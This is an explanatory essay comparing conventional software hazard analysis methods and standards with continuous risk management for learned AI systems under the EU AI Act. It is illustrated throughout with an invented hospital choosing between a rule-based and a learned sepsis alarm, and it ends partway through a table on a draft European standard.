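# Lifecycle risk management for AI systems compared with conventional software hazard analysis

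## Hazards, risk and why learned software is different

Software can contribute to injury when it doses a drug, brakes a train or decides which patient a nurse sees first. Engineers address this possibility through hazard analysis and risk management. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could contribute to harm, and for the requirements that would prevent it. Risk management is the wider process in which an organisation finds hazards, estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, reduces the risk, and monitors the system in use. Engineers developed both practices for machinery and for programs that people wrote line by line. Some safety-relevant software now learns its behaviour from data instead. Much, but not all, of the older practice carries over to these learned systems.

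### Two sepsis alarms

The comparison uses an invented example throughout. A hospital treats 20,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment.

The hospital can choose between two alarms. Alarm A sounds when readings such as temperature and heart rate exceed written thresholds. Alarm B is a learned system that its developer trained on past patient records, each labeled to show whether the patient developed sepsis. Alarm B detects 80% of sepsis cases and stays silent for 90% of other patients. Over a year, it catches 800 cases, misses 200, and gives false alarms for 1,900 of the 19,000 patients without sepsis.

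The hospital and its alarms are hypothetical, but their numbers are fairly close to real ones. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that use version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned alarm made by the health-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters, depending on the site. At the score threshold that caught 60% of cases, the model raised no alarm for 83% to 96% of patients without sepsis. Alarm B is better than the real model was at the two weakest sites, where the figures were 83% and 88%, because lowering the threshold to catch 80% of cases would have caused more false alarms there.

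### From hazard to harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 14971, its risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (ISO, 2019). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which someone or something is exposed to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.

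For the alarms, the terms form a chain:

- **Cause:** a programmer enters the wrong threshold in Alarm A, or Alarm B's training records contain too few patients of a certain kind.
- **Hazard:** the alarm is silent while a patient develops sepsis.
- **Hazardous situation:** the ward relies on the alarm, and nobody examines the patient.
- **Harm:** treatment starts late, and the patient suffers organ damage or dies.

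The chain of events from hazard to harm can stop at any step. An experienced nurse may notice the patient without the alarm, so the hazard causes no harm. The probability of harm therefore depends on the ward as well as the alarm, and Alarm B's 200 missed cases can't be counted as 200 injuries.

Convention partly determines which link in such a chain is called the hazard. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* gives the example of software that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all fit the definition "potential source of harm". The consultancy therefore reserves the word "hazard" for the last link before the hazardous situation, which makes the bug a root cause. This convention is useful here because it gives the two alarms the same hazard and the same harm, so they differ only in their causes and in how an engineer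 can find those causes.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard in support of the EU's AI Act, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so an alarm that worked less well for one ethnic group could raise a question of discrimination in addition to the medical one. "Risk" can also mean the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad, such as a hospital's risk of overspending on Alarm B. ISO/IEC (2024), in a technical report on functional safety and AI, lists this definition next to the safety one. From here on, risk means risk of harm.

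### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers sort failures by their origin, because the origin determines what can be done about them. The usual definitions come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and Ladkin (2018) quotes them in full in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation. Nobody can tell which of 10,000 identical pumps will break next, but their owner can count how many break each year and plan for that rate.

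A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, and a note in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry gives its probability under those conditions as 1.

Software failures belong in this second class because code does not wear out. Suppose the programmer of Alarm A forgot about patients with no recorded temperature. The alarm then stays silent for every such patient, in every hospital that installs it. Reinstalling the program does not fix the fault, and a second copy running alongside fails at the same moment. Some software failures look random even though they come from a flaw in the design. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two threads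 of a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time, which causes a failure that comes and goes with the timing.

This is why aviation engineers treat hardware and software differently. They give hardware a numerical limit on its probability of failure, while for software they set a level of development rigour that rises with the severity of the possible effects (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

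It is tempting to put a learned model on the hardware side, since its developers describe it with error rates. Pai shows why that is wrong. A model that has stopped learning is a fixed function: the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Its errors are systematic. The error rate comes from the inputs, some of which arrive more often than others:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term e(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and p(x) is the probability that the input arrives. Suppose Alarm B's 200 missed patients all take a drug that slows the heart, and the alarm misses every sepsis patient on the drug. The hospital then opens a cardiac ward, and 400 of its 1,000 sepsis patients are on the drug. Detection falls from 80% to 60%, although the model has not changed.

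The formula also holds for Alarm A, so it does not by itself distinguish learned software from written software. It does show that an error rate is only as reliable as the knowledge of which inputs the system will receive. The events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict, according to a note in IEC 61508.

Khlaaf describes machine learning models as non-deterministic. This seems to contradict Pai, but the two are mostly discussing different systems, and Khlaaf is concerned with large general-purpose models. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Even then, no component has degraded, and IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure.

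### How learned behaviour differs from designed behaviour

If both alarms fail systematically, they must differ in how an engineer finds the flaw. For Alarm A, a reviewer can read the rule, ask a clinician whether the threshold is right, and notice that the rule has no instruction for a missing temperature. The reviewer can work out the alarm's behaviour from its design, though this is laborious in a large program.

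For Alarm B, the developer chose a type of model, a list of inputs, a measure of error and a training procedure. The training run then set the model's internal numbers. Khlaaf argues that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer could approve every line of the training program and still not know whether the alarm will sound for a patient on a heart-slowing drug. Rigorous development methods assume that the way engineers design and build a system determines its functional properties, and Khlaaf concludes that this assumption fails for learned models.

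Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a model's predictions for individuals can vary when its design stays the same. They trained models of several types 100 times each on simulated data. In one set of runs, they kept the data fixed too and changed only the random seed, which controls the model's starting numbers and the order in which it sees the records. With 500 training records, a neural network of 33,841 parameters had an average accuracy of about 73%, which hardly changed between runs, but its estimates for individuals varied. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the central 95% of estimates covered about 14 percentage points. Drawing a fresh set of 500 records for each run widened the spread to 49 points. The paper calls the two effects comparable in size, but these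 figures do not support that. Two versions of Alarm B could thus have the same design, training set and test score but give different risk estimates for the patient in bed 12.

The same experiment shows that learning does not always have this effect. A logistic regression, a simple formula with six parameters in this case, gave identical estimates on every run when fitted with a deterministic method, and it was about as accurate as the networks. Variation between runs also does not always change a decision. On data from a real trial of heart-attack patients, much of the variation in the networks' estimates occurred well above the 7% risk level at which treatment would change. How far a learned system's design leaves its behaviour open therefore varies, and depends partly on the developer's choice of model.

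Learned systems also depend on their data in a way that written rules do not. ISO/IEC warns that a model is incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases, and that further training on common cases can steer it away from rare but critical ones. The labels matter too. Many sepsis models learn from an onset time that researchers calculate using Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. Their answers came on average 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that reproduced its labels perfectly could still be late by the clinicians' standard.

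Inputs can also mislead if they reflect what clinicians already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic model on predictions made before doctors began treatment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, the model scored 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis but only 0.47 before the first signs of treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicion. For example, a doctor's order for a blood culture appears in the record, and the model may have learned to rely on it. Learned alarms don't have to have this flaw. In the study by Wong and colleagues, version 2 scored between 0.80 and 0.90 before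 the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

A learned system can perform worse when its surroundings change, even if its data was good. The score at which version 2 caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A threshold of 37 at the first site would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there. Each site had tuned the model on its own records, so the gap reflects differences between the tuned models as well as between the patients. Performance can also decline over time, which is known as drift. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on records from 2008–2010 missed one more of every 11 sepsis cases in 2017–2019 and gave seven more false alarms for every 89 patients without sepsis. Written thresholds can go out of date too, but anyone reading Alarm A's rule can see the assumptions behind it.

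None of this makes learned software wholly new. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that hardware and software behaved in baffling ways long before machine learning, and that developers who believed machine learning was unique largely gave up requirements engineering, the work of stating in advance what a system must do. The criticism is fair for much of Alarm B. Nobody can write a complete rule for which patients will develop sepsis, which is why the alarm uses a learned model. But its maker can still require the alarm to show a fault when laboratory results stop arriving, and check this by ordinary means.

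The standards bodies are taking a similar middle course. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts software into technology classes. The standard is sufficient for class I, but class II also has to meet requirements from a separate AI specification. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

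### Hazard analysis as a part of risk management

People often compare the hazard analysis of conventional software with the risk management of AI, and find the second much broader. It is broader by definition, whatever the technology. Khlaaf notes that writers on AI often conflate risk management with the assessment that forms one part of it. ISO keeps the activities apart:

| Activity | What the manufacturer does | For either sepsis alarm |
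|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Identifies hazards and estimates the risk | Lists silence during sepsis as a hazard and estimates how often harm follows |
| Risk evaluation | Compares the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk | Decides whether that risk is acceptable |
| Risk control | Chooses and carries out measures to reduce the risk | Tells wards to keep up their routine checks |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews experience from use | Counts missed cases and false alarms |

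Hazard analysis belongs mainly in the first row, although the safety requirements it produces feed into risk control. All four rows apply to Alarm A, because ISO 14971 covers software that is itself a medical device throughout its life cycle, from conception to disposal. Comparing Alarm A's hazard analysis with Alarm B's entire risk management process would therefore exaggerate the difference, so it is fairer to compare the two alarms row by row.

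The draft European standard for AI closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard. CEN-CENELEC adopted an existing definition of risk management and added that the work is continuous and lasts for the system's entire life cycle. The draft also has a separate main clause on testing, which ISO 14971 lacks.

The comparison covers scope, evidence and monitoring. Scope is the range of uses, conditions and harms that the work has to cover. Evidence is what can justify releasing a system whose behaviour cannot be determined from its design. Monitoring is what the maker and the hospital must watch after release, and what should prompt them to revisit the analysis.

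## How conventional software hazard analysis works

Engineers follow a fairly settled procedure to analyse hazards in conventional software. They define the system, list its hazards, trace the causes, set safety requirements, choose how rigorously to develop the software, and verify the result. They also keep a hazard log throughout. Two standards describe this procedure in detail.

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), covers American military systems. The current version is Change 1 of September 2023, according to the catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A successor may follow, as slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, describe a working group that had listed 62 gaps in the standard by 2024. The other text, IEC 61508, has a second edition from 2010 that is still in force. The software part of its third edition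 entered the final approval stage in June 2026.

Neither standard is the natural choice for a sepsis alarm. IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with the separate IEC 60601 series, and the maker of Alarm A would work mainly from ISO 14971. But ISO 14971 follows much the same steps, and it has no scheme of its own for grading software.

### From the system definition to the hazard log

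Analysts first define the boundary of the system. The Department of Defense counts people, data and facilities as parts of a system, along with hardware and software. Alarm A's system therefore includes the laboratory that sends blood results and the nurse who answers the alarm. Analysts also record the intended use and the environment, because an alarm designed for a quiet ward may be unsafe in an emergency department.

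They then list the hazards, using accident records, lessons from similar systems and knowledge of the users. For Alarm A, the main hazard is that it stays silent while a patient develops sepsis. Frequent false alarms might be another, if they lead nurses to ignore the sound.

Analysts next look for the causes of each hazard. Alarm A sounds when a patient's heart rate is above 90 and the blood level of lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis, is above 2 millimoles per litre. Suppose its one fault is that it reads a missing lactate result as zero. Zero is below the threshold, so the alarm stays silent however ill the patient is.

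This program may still meet its specification. Khlaaf separates system requirements, which state what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it can cause even when it works as specified. "Sound the alarm when both readings exceed their thresholds" is a system requirement, and the faulty program arguably meets it. "Tell the nurse about any patient the alarm cannot assess" is a safety requirement, which analysts would add to the specification if they found the lactate fault.

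Analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability. In MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill someone is Catastrophic, the highest of four severity categories. Six probability levels run from Frequent to Eliminated, and a table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. A Catastrophic hazard is a Serious risk if its probability is Remote, and still a Medium risk if its probability is Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A hazard is rated Eliminated only if it has been removed altogether, and the Department of Defense does not accept warnings or training as a way to achieve that rating.

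The choice of remedy follows the same preference. The best remedy is a design that eliminates the hazard, followed by a design that reduces the risk, then protective devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For the lactate fault, the maker could show "not assessed" on the screen when a result is missing, or ask nurses to watch for missing results. Relying on nurses alone would be a poor remedy for a hazard that can kill. Alarm A is a warning device, so it ranks fourth of five as a protection against untreated sepsis.

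After choosing a measure, the team checks that it is in place and that it works. Someone with the necessary authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also agree.

The hazard log keeps all of this in one place. Alarm A's entry for silence would list the possible accident, the risk before and after treatment, the measures the team considered and those it chose, the evidence that the chosen measures work, and who accepted the remaining risk.

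### Four methods for tracing causes

The lactate fault is hard to find, though a programmer who knows about it can fix it in minutes. Engineers commonly use four methods to look for such faults. Each has a different starting point, so engineers tend to find different problems with each one.

**Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts with a list of components and their functions. For each component, an analyst lists the ways it could fail, traces each failure to its effect on the whole system, and notes how it would be detected. Many teams also score the failures for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and address the highest-scoring ones first. The output is a worksheet with a row for each failure.

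Alarm A's worksheet would have a row for the laboratory connection, with "delivers no result" as a possible failure. An analyst who traces that failure through the program would find the zero and see that the alarm stays silent. But lactate is also missing when no doctor has ordered the test. In that case every component is working, so the worksheet may have no row for it. Khlaaf notes that FMEA targets only defects in components, and that engineers are meant to use it within a broader process that covers the whole system's behaviour.

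**Fault tree analysis** works backward from one unwanted event, using a description of the design. The analyst asks what could directly cause the event, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events, which need no further explanation. In the resulting diagram, an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analysis also produces a list of the smallest combinations of causes that produce the unwanted event. If the basic events have known probabilities and are independent, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the unwanted event, multiplying the probabilities at each AND gate.

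For Alarm A, the unwanted event could be that a patient with sepsis gets neither an alarm nor an examination. One combination has three parts: the lactate result is missing, the program reads missing results as zero, and no nurse notices the patient. Suppose the result is missing for 5% of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients, and nurses overlook 20% of patients when no alarm sounds:

P = 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01

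That is ten patients a year. The 1 in the middle is the probability of the software fault, which occurs whenever its conditions do. The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful here. Doctors tend not to order a lactate test for patients who don't look ill, and nurses are likely to overlook the same patients, so the true number could be well above ten. A fault tree also includes only the causes that the analyst thought of. If nobody asks how the program handles a missing result, the tree leaves out that cause and the total is too low.

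A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps analysts think of ways a system could deviate from its intended behavior. Chemical engineers developed it for flows through pipes. A team takes a diagram of the design and applies a list of guide words to each flow. One list, from the industrial equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, includes "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For each deviation, the team records the causes, the effects, the existing protection and any change it recommends.

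Software carries information instead of liquid, so some of the words need adapting. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a software version, SHARD, with five guide words. Applied to the flow of lactate results into Alarm A, they might give this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect on Alarm A |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No result arrives | The program reads zero, and the alarm is silent |
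| Commission | An old result arrives again | The alarm may judge the patient on yesterday's blood |
| Early | The result arrives before the patient's record is open | The program may discard it and read zero |
| Late | The result arrives after four hours | The alarm is silent for four hours |
| Value | The result is in milligrams per decilitre | Lactate looks nine times too high, and false alarms follow |

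Three of the five words lead the team to the lactate fault, whether or not a component broke. However, the team examines one flow at a time, so it can miss a hazard that needs two deviations at once. The words also only prompt questions, so someone still has to know or find out what the program does with an empty field.

**Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even if nothing breaks. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divide it into five steps, which for Alarm A would go as follows:

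1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is death or injury from untreated sepsis. The hazard is silence while a patient develops sepsis.
2. **Model the control structure.** The laboratory informs the alarm, the alarm alerts the nurse, and the nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** These are actions, or failures to act, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Alarm A gives no alert when a patient has sepsis and the lactate result is missing.
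4. **Identify loss scenarios.** These explain why the unsafe action might occur and lead to a loss. The program treats "no result" as "normal result", and the nurse takes silence to mean that the alarm has assessed the patient.
5. **Derive safety requirements.** The alarm must distinguish "no sign of sepsis" from "not assessed", and the nurse must be able to see which one applies.

In this example, STPA mainly adds the nurse's misunderstanding to the analysis. This matters because correcting the zero would not be enough. If the program marked the value as unknown but took no further action, the nurse would still hear nothing. However, STPA does not produce a probability, so the hospital would not learn from it whether the problem affects one patient a year or fifty.

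Stefanakos and colleagues applied SHARD and STPA to MammoBot, a prototype robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state rather than from component failures. This is some evidence that methods centred on components are too narrow, although SHARD and STPA are best at finding these kinds of hazard.

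All four methods usually examine a description of the system, which the program may not match. For example, Alarm A's design document might require a flag for missing results, but a programmer might have used a database function that returns zero for an empty field. The alarm could then stay silent even if the whole analysis was correct. Only examining or testing the program itself would reveal the fault.

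### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known case in which a hazard analysis missed software hazards involves the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some died of their injuries. Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 article.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed part of any correction the operator made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam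 kept its X-ray strength and reached the patient without passing through the target and filter.

The accident came from the way the program handled two tasks at once, combined with an operator who had become fast at typing. The magnets, the turntable and every other part worked, and the computer executed its instructions correctly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault, but it had independent hardware interlocks that prevented an overdose. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

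AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree. It left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and it attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random disturbances. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. After the second accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It changed the design and claimed that the new one was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but four more overdoses followed.

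The accidents show that a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and that analysts who look only for broken parts may not find out why. Reliable parts still matter, since the Therac-20's interlocks protected patients only because they worked.

### Grading software without a failure rate

AECL's 10⁻¹¹ is what can happen when a method demands a probability for software and nobody has one. The Department of Defense addresses the problem directly. It considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out estimating it from historical data, since most software is specific to its application. MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Severity and control together give a number from 1 to 5, the software criticality index:

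| Degree of control | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time to intervene, or shows information that someone must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs another party to complete its command, or informs critical decisions that have several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
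| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing that the developer must do. At index 1, the developer analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conducts in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

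Alarm A's failure could contribute to a death, so its severity is Catastrophic. Its degree of control depends on the ward. If nurses rely on the alarm to tell them whom to examine, it belongs in the second row and gets index 1. If the ward has several independent ways of noticing sepsis, the third row may fit better, giving it index 2. The index could determine whether anyone finds the lactate fault. If the zero comes from a database function and does not appear in the design, the code analysis done at index 1 is likely to reveal it, while at index 2 the developer depends on someone testing a patient without a lactate result.

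If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program manager must either pay for them or seek formal acceptance of the gap as a High risk. But the index does not measure risk, as the Department of Defense points out, and completing the tasks does not show how often the software will fail.

IEC 61508 takes a different route. It grades a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how reliably the function has to work. The grade is the safety integrity level (SIL), and itemis, a software company, gives the values as follows:

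| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the risk. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once in 10 years, and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2. The standard offers several example methods for setting the level and leaves the choice to the industry concerned.

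The on-demand column is for functions that operate at most about once a year. Alarm A must detect 1,000 sepsis cases a year, so the hourly column would apply. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If lactate results are missing for 50 sepsis patients a year, the fault would silence the alarm about once a week, which is too often even for SIL 1.

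These figures describe random hardware failures. For software, a SIL works more like the military index, because a higher level brings stricter development requirements. According to the introduction to IEC 61508, nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard still lets a developer who meets all the requirements claim the target figure for a function. A SIL 3 claim therefore means that the developer followed the practices for that level, which the standard bases on industrial experience and judgement. It doesn't require anyone to have observed the software failing on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Requiring these practices is a reasonable way to set a minimum for the quality of the work, but following them is a weak basis for putting the figure into a fault tree.

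### After release

Most conventional hazard analysis methods examine a design, but the standards also require analysis after the product ships. Intertek's *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle* (2026) lists eleven phases, ending with one for operation, maintenance and modification and one for decommissioning. Planning for operation and maintenance comes before anyone builds the system. IEC 61508 has separate clauses on operation, modification and disposal. Before modifying the system, users must analyse the effect on safety, then return to the earliest phase the change affects and repeat the work from there.

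The Department of Defense has the program office maintain the hazard log for as long as the system exists. Accident reports or user feedback may reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is higher than the team thought. Someone with authority must then formally accept the revised risk.

ISO 14971 sets similar duties for manufacturers of medical devices. A manufacturer must actively collect information during and after production, including reports from users and published information about similar devices. It must review whether the information reveals an unrecognised hazard or a risk that is no longer acceptable, and act if it does. If a ward reported that Alarm A had stayed silent for a patient with no lactate result, the manufacturer would have to reopen the risk analysis, consider every hospital using the same version, and probably correct the program.

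These duties are based on the assumption that the product behaves the same way until someone changes it. The maker analyses one version, releases it, and revisits the analysis when it receives a complaint or an engineer proposes a change. The Department of Defense suggests that safety staff take part in configuration control, the process for approving changes, so that they hear of each one, and this works well for changes that someone has to request.

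The standards do not also assume that the surroundings stay fixed. The Department of Defense also tells program offices to consider changes in users, missions and connected systems. If the laboratory stops testing lactate at weekends, more patients will go without an alarm from Alarm A, even though its program is the same. Anyone who has read Alarm A's rule can foresee this and put it in the hazard log. Alarm B's maker can freeze the model but has no written rule to help it foresee such effects.

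## What continuous risk management requires of AI providers

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk AI systems and sets out the process. This duty falls on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, then markets it under its own name. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer and has different duties.

Alarm B would probably count as high-risk. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety-regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Medical devices are among the products covered, and most software that informs treatment decisions needs such an assessment.

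Alarm A is probably not an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate its output, while Alarm A only compares two readings with fixed thresholds. But the legal distinction does not exactly match the one between learned and hand-written software, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added a list of AI technologies that includes expert systems, whose rules people usually write.

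### The process in Article 9

A provider must establish, carry out, document and maintain a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, defines this as a continuous, iterative process that runs through the AI system's whole life cycle, with regular review and updating. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
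2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks identified in step 1.

Step 3 brings experience from use into the analysis. Suppose Alarm B's maker did not know about the problem with the heart-slowing drug, and detection falls when the hospital opens its cardiac ward. The monitoring system that Article 72 requires should pick up the fall, and the maker must then evaluate a risk that was not on its original list. ISO 14971 already requires medical device manufacturers to do something similar, so this step is new mainly to providers in other fields.

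Read literally, the four steps would let a provider evaluate a risk from misuse and then do nothing about it, because misuse appears in step 2 but not in step 1, and step 4 refers back only to step 1. Nurses might misuse Alarm B, for instance, by taking its silence as proof that a patient is well and skipping their routine checks. A later paragraph largely closes this gap by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, as far as technically feasible.

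Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Alarm B's maker can't hire more night nurses for an understaffed hospital, but it can tell the hospital to expect about seven alarms a day (800 correct and 1,900 false a year) so that the hospital can plan its shifts. Because supplying information counts, Article 9 covers many risks that a provider might otherwise treat as the deployer's problem. Whether a provider can "reasonably" reduce the other risks is open to dispute.

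After the provider has taken its measures, the residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. A ward faces the risks from missed cases and false alarms at the same time, so the two together might be unacceptable even if each is tolerable alone. The provider must first reduce risk through design, then add protective measures against what remains, and then give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. MIL-STD-882E uses the same order of preference, but with five levels instead of three. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have.

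Measures can interfere with each other, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider how they interact with the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and human oversight. Lowering Alarm B's threshold would catch more than 80% of sepsis cases but also cause more false alarms, and nurses might then take each alarm less seriously.

### Testing against limits set in advance

Providers must test a high-risk system to find the most suitable risk management measures and to confirm that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. They must test before release and, as appropriate, during development. The European Commission's text requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

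Suppose Alarm B's maker required 90% accuracy, meaning the alarm had to judge 90% of all patients correctly. Alarm B is right about 800 patients with sepsis and 17,100 without it, which is 17,900 out of 20,000, or 89.5%, so it would fail. A broken alarm that never sounded would pass with 95%, because it would be right about all 19,000 patients without sepsis. A suitable test would set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms. The maker also has to choose the metrics and limits before seeing the results, since otherwise it could report whichever metric made the alarm look best.

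A probabilistic threshold suits a learned system because its provider expects some errors. A developer can claim a software safety integrity level by following prescribed practices, but to show that a system meets a probabilistic threshold, the provider has to measure the system's performance. That measurement is valid only for patients like those in the test, so a provider could set its limits properly, pass the test, and still miss the problem in the cardiac ward.

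Providers may run the tests in real-world conditions. Outside regulatory sandboxes, which are test schemes supervised by an authority, the Act originally allowed this only for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Union extended the option in 2026 to AI in regulated products, so Alarm B's maker could test the alarm on a working ward, subject to safeguards and the existing rules on testing medical devices.

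Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For Alarm B, this means checking which patients' records were used for training. A healthy baby's heart normally beats more than 90 times a minute, and a model trained only on adults might treat that as a sign of illness.

### Combining Article 9 with existing procedures

A manufacturer of medical devices already has a risk management process, and Article 9 lets it combine that process with the one the article requires. Alarm B's maker can keep one list of hazards and include in it the risks to fundamental rights that medical device law does not cover in the same way.

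Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where providers may set aside parts of the Act, including Article 9, because the law on their product gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the procedures. The amendments remove machinery from the Act's direct scope for most purposes, and the Commission will instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. How much of Article 9 will apply separately to Alarm B is therefore still undecided.

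### The draft European standard

Article 9 states what a provider must achieve and leaves most of the organisation of the work open. The draft standard *AI Risk Management*, numbered prEN 18228, is meant to fill this in. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, prepared it at the Commission's request and submitted it for enquiry, a round of comments and voting by national members, in May 2026. Its main clauses are these, with invented examples of what a provider might do under each:

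| Clause | Subjects | Possible example for Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Risk management system | Management responsibilities, staff competence, criteria for acceptable risk, plan, file | Managers adopt a policy for deciding how many missed cases are acceptable |
| 5. Process and life cycle | How the process relates to the stages of the system's life | The maker assigns tasks to each stage, from first design to withdrawal |
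| 6. Risk analysis | Intended purpose, misuse, hazards, estimation | A doctor points out that some drugs slow the heart |
| 7. Risk evaluation | Evaluation of the estimated risks | The maker compares the expected harm with its criteria |
| 8. Testing | Test plan, real-world testing, monitoring and reporting of tests | The maker fixes the required detection rate before the test |
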